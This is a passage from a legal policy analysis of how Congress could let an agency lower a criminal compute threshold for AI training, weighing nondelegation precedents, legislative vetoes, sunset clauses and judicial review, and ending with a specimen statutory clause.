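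Urgent cases follow a separate procedure, in which a temporary order takes effect before Parliament approves it and lapses unless both Houses do so within a set period. The advisory council published a report on orphines, a type of opioid, on April 30, 2026. The UK Parliament's *Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 (Temporary Class Drug) Order 2026* (2026) records that the order was signed on June 8 and reached Parliament on June 10. *Circular 002/2026* (2026), a government notice to law enforcement, states that the order put seven orphines under temporary control from June 11. Full control, including a ban on possession, requires Parliament to approve a further order.

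Under both the temporary British procedure and the 30-day rule in the draft AI agreement, an official acts at once and another body decides whether the change continues. In Britain that body is the elected legislature, but under the agreement it would be representatives of two governments. A British minister with similar powers over a compute threshold could bring a new limit into force about six weeks after an expert report, and members of Parliament would still have to vote on it.

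Congress could not copy the British procedure exactly. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the President. Congress could require a joint resolution to approve each new compute threshold, and could guarantee a quick vote on it, but like an ordinary bill, the resolution would need the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

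## Drafting a delegation that could survive

If Congress does not want to vote on every new compute threshold, it can limit the Agency's power in the statute. Each limit addresses a particular legal objection, but most make the threshold slower to change or less accurate.

### A purpose and required findings

A stated purpose and required findings answer the objection that Congress has left the policy to the Agency. The wartime price law upheld in *Yakus v. United States* (1944) shows how broad a delegation they can support. Congress told the Price Administrator to set maximum prices that were "generally fair and equitable" and served the law's purposes, such as preventing inflation. The Administrator had to consider early October 1941 prices as far as practicable and publish the reasons for each regulation. The Supreme Court held that these standards and the published reasons let Congress,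 the courts and the public check whether the Administrator had obeyed the law.

Justice Owen Roberts, dissenting, counted seven purposes in the price law and thought some of them conflicted. Low prices protect consumers but can discourage production, so the Administrator could defend almost any price by citing whichever purpose supported it. A compute law meant to promote safety, innovation and national competitiveness would have the same weakness. Congress should name one harm for the Agency to prevent, and should protect other interests through fixed limits on the Agency's power.

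The price law's baseline was flexible. The Administrator based beef prices on those of March 1942, after explaining why those of October 1941 were no longer practicable. A compute law may need similar flexibility, because a test stops being useful once every new model gets nearly full marks. But letting the Agency replace the tests would restore some of the discretion that a list of tests removes.

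Requiring findings also delays changes to the threshold. The Agency can find that a smaller training run produces a dangerous model only after somebody has trained one, so the lower threshold will never cover the first such model.

### Limits on the number

A floor answers the objection that no member of Congress voted to punish small training runs, but it also means that the law eventually stops covering dangerous models. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every 8.4 months, a threshold lowered at the same rate from 10^26 operations reaches a floor of 10^24 after about four years and eight months. After that, the threshold can't fall any further, and developers can build equally capable models below it.

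If the Agency can also raise the threshold, Congress needs to set an upper limit. Otherwise, a President who disliked the law could have the Agency set the threshold at 10^30 and in effect repeal the crime. A sensible upper limit is the last threshold Congress enacted. The Agency could then reverse a mistaken reduction, which the guided statute does not allow. But if models above that limit proved harmless, their developers would have to wait for Congress to act.

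A limit on how much each revision can change the threshold protects developers from sudden shifts and limits the damage from a bad measurement. Suppose the Agency may lower the threshold once a year, by no more than half. A developer planning a run of 4 × 10^25 operations under a threshold of 10^26 would know that the run could not become a crime until the Agency had lowered the threshold twice, at least a year apart.

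This protection makes the threshold less accurate when algorithms improve quickly. With an 8.4-month halving time, the compute needed falls about 19-fold in three years, but three revisions lower the threshold only 8-fold, leaving it about 2.4 times too high. At Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold fall each year, it would be 125 times too high. Congress could allow larger reductions in an emergency, but it would then have to define "emergency" strictly.

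### Reductions that expire

Like the class-wide fentanyl order, each reduction could expire after a fixed period, such as two years, unless Congress enacted the new threshold. No official could then make a reduction permanent.

An expiry date also makes it easier for Congress to take the power back. Justice Gorsuch explained the problem in his concurrence in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a case about the President's power to fire agency heads. Congress can delegate a power by a simple majority, but a President who wants to keep it can veto a bill to reclaim it, so Congress may need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. With an expiry date, the power ends unless Congress votes to continue it. At the Constitutional Convention of 1787, James Madison predicted that in doubtful cases legislators would limit how long a law lasted, so that it would need renewal instead of repeal.

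The disadvantage is that the threshold could go from 2.5 × 10^25 back to 10^26 because Congress was busy, even if the danger had grown. Developers might also schedule large runs for the day after the expected expiry. The statute should specify whether prosecutors can still bring charges for runs done while the lower threshold was in force.

### Civil penalties first

A more cautious statute would attach only civil penalties to a new threshold until Congress enacts it for criminal use. The Agency would never define a crime, so a court would have no reason to decide whether criminal delegations need a stricter standard. The civil rule could take effect as quickly as any other regulation.

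Civil penalties may be too weak to deter some developers. A company that spends more than $100 million on a training run might treat a $1 million fine as a small expense. A fine of several times the cost of the compute would deter most companies, but not a group that was planning an attack or had no assets to lose. Congress should also have the Agency sue for the fine in federal court, because developers could argue that they have a right to a jury. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people accused of securities fraud have that right when the SEC seeks civil penalties.

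### Three ways to involve Congress

Congress can ask the Agency for recommendations, require congressional approval before a new threshold takes effect, or keep the power to disapprove the threshold afterwards. The main practical difference is what happens when Congress does nothing.

| Procedure | Result if Congress does nothing | What it takes to stop a new threshold | Constitutional? |
|---|---|---|---|
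| Recommendation | The old threshold stays | Either chamber declines to pass a bill | Yes |
| Required approval | The old threshold stays | Either chamber declines to approve | Yes |
| Disapproval by joint resolution | The new threshold applies | Both chambers and the President, or two-thirds of both chambers | Yes |
| One-house veto | The new threshold applies | A vote in one chamber | No |

The one-house veto used to be common. Between 1932 and 1975, Congress put 295 veto procedures of various kinds into 196 statutes. The Supreme Court ended the practice in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). An immigration law let the Attorney General cancel a person's deportation, but let either chamber of Congress overrule that decision. The Attorney General allowed Jagdish Chadha to stay in the country, but the House voted to deport him.

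The Court held that the House's vote was lawmaking because it changed the legal rights of people outside Congress, and lawmaking requires passage by both chambers and presentation to the President. The same reasoning would apply if the Agency lowered the compute threshold to 5 × 10^25 operations and the Senate alone voted to cancel the change. The Senate's vote would aim to make an unlicensed run of 6 × 10^25 operations lawful again, so it would also be lawmaking and would have no legal effect. A vote of both chambers would fail too if it was not presented to the President.

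Congress's lawyers in *Chadha* asked why the Attorney General could change people's rights without a vote if the House could not. The Court answered that an official acts within limits set by a statute, and judges can enforce those limits. That answer is convincing only if the statute sets real limits. This is another reason to avoid wording as loose as the open-ended statute's. Justice Byron White, dissenting, defended the legislative veto as a useful way for Congress to supervise the powers it had delegated.

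The ruling leaves the other three procedures available. A recommendation is the easiest to ignore, since Congress may never vote on it. Required approval can include a deadline for a vote and a ban on amendments, but either chamber can change its own rules and abandon a promise to vote. The REINS Act, which the House passed in 2023 but the Senate did not, would have required Congress to approve every major federal regulation.

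Disapproval is fastest, because the threshold changes without waiting for Congress. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 already lets Congress cancel a new regulation by joint resolution, under procedures that speed up the vote. But the President can veto the resolution and would usually want to, since the regulation came from the President's own administration. Disapproval therefore works best just after a new President takes office. It can also restrict the agency too much, because the Act forbids the agency to reissue a rule in "substantially the same" form. If Congress canceled a threshold of 5 × 10^25, a developer could argue that the Agency had lost the power to choose 4 × 10^25 later.

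An agency also cannot treat Congress's failure to disapprove as a vote in favor. The Court in *Chadha* rejected the idea that Congress can enact an official's proposal by staying silent. A waiting period gives legislators time to object, but it does not fix an invalid delegation.

### Separating measurement, rulemaking and prosecution

Congress could have a technical institute measure progress, a cabinet secretary set the threshold, and the Justice Department prosecute violations. This division would ease Justice Marshall's due process concern in *Touby* and make it harder for an agency to pick self-serving measurements. It would also cause delay, because the secretary could not act until the institute finished its work.

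Until recently, a drafter might have had an independent commission set the threshold. The usual model was the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Its five members served seven-year terms, and the President could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump fired two of them in March 2025 without claiming any of those grounds. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the President in *Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), which had protected FTC commissioners.

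Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power because it issues binding rules, enforces them and files lawsuits, so the President must be able to remove the people who run it. A commission that set a criminal compute threshold would also issue binding rules, so the President could almost certainly remove its members at will, even if their statute protected them. On the same day, the Court upheld job protections for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of its distinct history, but a new AI commission would have no such history.

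A measuring institute might keep some independence. Roberts noted that bodies with purely investigative and informative powers may count as helping Congress legislate. An institute that measured *G*, the gain in algorithmic efficiency, and only reported it to Congress would fit that description fairly well. Under the indexed statute, however, the same measurement would automatically change the criminal threshold, and a court would be more likely to call that executive power. Congress probably has to choose between giving the measurement direct legal force and protecting the institute's leaders from removal.

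Procedural checks are still available. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests minimum attendance rules and supermajority votes for commissions. Suppose a five-member commission needs four votes to lower the threshold and no party may hold more than three seats. If the President fired the two members from the other party, the remaining three could not lower it, even if a reduction were necessary.

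*Slaughter* also changes the argument about delegation. Justice Kavanaugh had suggested a tougher test for independent agencies in *Consumers' Research*, but few such agencies now remain. Gorsuch worries instead about presidential control. Agencies can still create regulatory crimes, he wrote, but "now the pen ultimately rests in the President's hand." The President also supervises federal prosecutors, so dividing the work between two departments provides less protection than it appears to. A rule that makes any reduction invalid without the institute's published evidence is a more dependable safeguard. A President could replace the institute's director, but the new director would still need evidence that could hold up in court.

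Congress must also plan for the possibility that a court strikes down one of its restrictions on the Agency. Courts usually remove the unconstitutional restriction and leave the agency's power in place, as the Supreme Court did in *Chadha*. Nielson (2026), in *The American Presidency Post-Slaughter*, calls the cumulative effect of such rulings "severability stacking" and asks whether Congress would have granted so much power if it had known that all the restrictions would disappear. For a criminal threshold, Congress can settle that question in advance by providing that the Agency's power ends if a court invalidates any restriction on it.

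### Challenging the threshold in court

A developer could sue the Agency when it publishes a new threshold, or wait and challenge the threshold after an indictment. Congress can restrict challenges after indictment if it gives developers a fair chance to sue when the threshold is published.

The defendants in *Yakus* had sold wholesale beef above the maximum price. The trial judge refused to hear their evidence that the price would force even an efficient wholesaler to sell at a loss. Congress had required anyone who objected to a price to protest to the Administrator within 60 days and then go to a special court, and had barred every other lower court from considering whether the regulation was valid. The defendants had never protested. The Supreme Court upheld their convictions because Congress may send challenges to a regulation to one court and prosecutions to another if the procedure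 gives people an adequate opportunity to be heard.

The Court had a practical reason for accepting this arrangement, since challenges in 85 district courts could have produced different prices in different places during a war. A compute threshold could have a similar problem if one judge upheld it in California and another rejected it in Texas. The Court did not decide whether the government could convict someone who was still pursuing the special procedure, or whether a defendant could always argue that a regulation was unconstitutional on its face.

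The Clean Air Act contained a similar restriction. It made violating an "emission standard" a crime but allowed challenges to those standards only in the D.C. Circuit. In *Adamo Wrecking Co. v. United States* (1978), the government charged a company with breaking an asbestos rule while demolishing a building in Detroit. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the company could still argue at its trial that the rule was not an emission standard. The rule told demolition companies which procedures to follow but set no limit on emissions, so the indictment failed.

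*Adamo* therefore lets a defendant ask whether a rule is the kind that Congress made it a crime to violate. If a compute statute made it a crime to exceed a "threshold" and the Agency instead issued a rule about testing, a developer could raise that defense even after the deadline for suing had passed. The defense would help less against an ordinary numerical threshold that the Agency had chosen badly. In *U.S. v. Ethyl*, a later Clean Air Act case, companies first challenged 1976 regulations in 1983. The appeals court observed that the Act's wording barred such a late challenge, and that it might have ended its analysis there if the Supreme Court had not decided *Adamo*.

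Justice Lewis Powell, who agreed with the result in *Adamo*, doubted that *Yakus* should apply fully in peacetime. The Clean Air Act then allowed only 30 days to challenge a rule in court, and he thought it unrealistic to expect small contractors around the country to learn of the rule in time. A new AI company could be in the same position, since it might not exist when the Agency publishes the threshold.

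*McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson Corp.* (2025) makes it harder for the government to argue that Congress barred a defense by implication. A chiropractic practice had sued over unwanted faxes, and an FCC order interpreted the law in a way that hurt its case. Although a statute gave the appeals courts exclusive power to determine the validity of such orders, the Supreme Court held, six to three, that the trial judge could decide independently whether the FCC had read the law correctly. Judges in enforcement cases can do this unless Congress clearly forbids it, as it did in the statute at issue in *Yakus*. *McLaughlin* was a civil case about legal interpretation, so it does not settle whether a criminal defendant can dispute the evidence behind a numerical threshold.

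*Loper Bright* ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so the judge in such a challenge would interpret the guided statute independently. Suppose the statute allows a reduction when smaller models "match" the capabilities of older ones. The judge would decide whether a model must equal the older ones on every test or only on average. If the Agency had read the word correctly, the judge would then ask only whether its evidence reasonably supported the finding. *Loper Bright* also recognizes that Congress may expressly give an agency discretion to define a term, within limits that courts enforce, but for a crime Congress would do better to define "match" itself.

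### What the judge decides and what the jury decides

Suppose the Agency lowers the limit to 5 × 10^25 operations and prosecutors charge a developer for an unlicensed run of 6 × 10^25. The developer's expert says the model behind the reduction actually used 9 × 10^25 operations, so the Agency had no basis for setting the limit that low. The judge would rule on that argument before trial. If the judge found the reduction invalid, the old limit of 10^26 would apply and the charge would fail.

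If the judge upheld the reduction, the jury would not reconsider it. The jurors would decide whether the developer's run exceeded 5 × 10^25 operations, and whether the developer lacked a license and had the required knowledge. In *Yakus*, the Court held that the same division between judge and jury did not violate the right to a jury trial, because the jury still decided whether the defendants had willfully disobeyed the price regulation.

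The Agency can lower the limit for everyone with only reasonable support for its estimate of how much compute another company's model used, but prosecutors must prove a defendant's total beyond a reasonable doubt. An estimate that could be wrong by 30 percent might therefore be good enough to lower the limit but too weak to convict a developer slightly above it.

### A specimen clause

The clause below is an illustration that combines several of these safeguards. It would replace the updating clause in the guided statute.

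> (a) To prevent mass-casualty attacks, the Secretary may by regulation lower the threshold after finding that a model trained with less compute passed the tests in Schedule A.
>
> (b) The new threshold must be at least 90 percent of the lowest training compute the Institute certifies for such a model, and at least one-quarter of the threshold Congress last enacted.
>
> (c) A reduction takes effect 90 days after publication and exempts training already under way. All reductions, and the power to make them, end two years after the first takes effect unless Congress enacts a new threshold.
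>
> (d) Anyone affected may petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of publication. A defendant may also challenge a reduction before trial.
>
> (e) The Secretary may reverse a reduction at any time.
>
> (f) If a court invalidates any limit in this section, all reductions and the power to make them end.

**Paragraph (a)** names one harm and one finding. Congress would write Schedule A, which would list the tests, the passing scores and the amount of inference compute allowed. The Secretary could not replace a test that had become too easy, so Congress would have to update the schedule.

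**Paragraph (b)** ties the number to evidence from a separate body. If the most efficient dangerous model used 4 × 10^25 operations, the Secretary could go no lower than 3.6 × 10^25. The 10 percent margin lets the law cover a second run of the same size. The Secretary also could not go below one-quarter of Congress's own number, even through a series of small reductions. At an 8.4-month halving time, that limit allows for about 17 months of progress.

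**Paragraph (c)** gives developers time to respond and requires a vote in Congress about every two years. To prevent abuse, the exemption for training already under way would need the safeguards described earlier, such as holding each developer to its existing plans.

**Paragraph (d)** offers an early challenge in a single court and keeps the defense for people who could not bring that challenge. Congress would accept some risk of conflicting decisions in return for a law that is easier to defend.

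**Paragraph (e)** allows a mistake to be corrected quickly. It requires no findings because a reversal only makes conduct lawful again, but a President could use it to help a favored company.

**Paragraph (f)** prevents the Secretary from keeping the power after a court has removed the limits on it.

This clause should easily pass the intelligible-principle test, and it would probably satisfy the stricter test Judge VanDyke proposed in *Pheasant*. For more protection, Congress could add that violations of a lowered threshold carry only civil penalties until Congress enacts the change.

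### The case for leaving the number to Congress

The hardest objection to answer is that the Secretary still chooses whether to make more conduct criminal. The word "may" in paragraph (a) lets the Secretary see a dangerous small model and do nothing, or lower the threshold only partway. In his *Slaughter* concurrence, Gorsuch wrote that Congress alone can make laws regulating private conduct, though it can leave details to others. A challenger would say that deciding whether a run of 4 × 10^25 operations should be punishable by prison is more than a detail.

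Congress could replace "may" with "shall" and specify the exact threshold that follows from the evidence. The clause would then resemble the contingent legislation that Gorsuch accepts, but the Secretary would have to lower the threshold even when the evidence was weak or a cheaper precaution would work. The government could also defend the original wording by citing *Yakus*, in which the Court accepted that an official's findings may require judgment. The government would probably win under current law, but it would be relying on precedents that three justices want to narrow.

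If Congress changed the number itself, nobody could challenge the delegation. The bill would need to replace only one figure, and voters would know who had made the decision. However, the threshold would fall out of date between votes. With a vote every two years and an 8.4-month halving time, it would be about seven times too high just before each vote. The specimen clause could reduce that error by no more than a factor of four, which is a modest gain for the constitutional risk. Between votes, the Agency could keep a lower licensing threshold up to date and enforce it with civil penalties, while Congress decided when prison was justified.

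Congress could also enact a schedule of declining thresholds, such as 10^26 operations in 2027, 5 × 10^25 in 2028 and 2.5 × 10^25 in 2029. Developers would know the thresholds years in advance, and no official would have to act to lower them. The schedule would be wrong if algorithms improved faster or slower than Congress expected, and correcting it would take another act of Congress.
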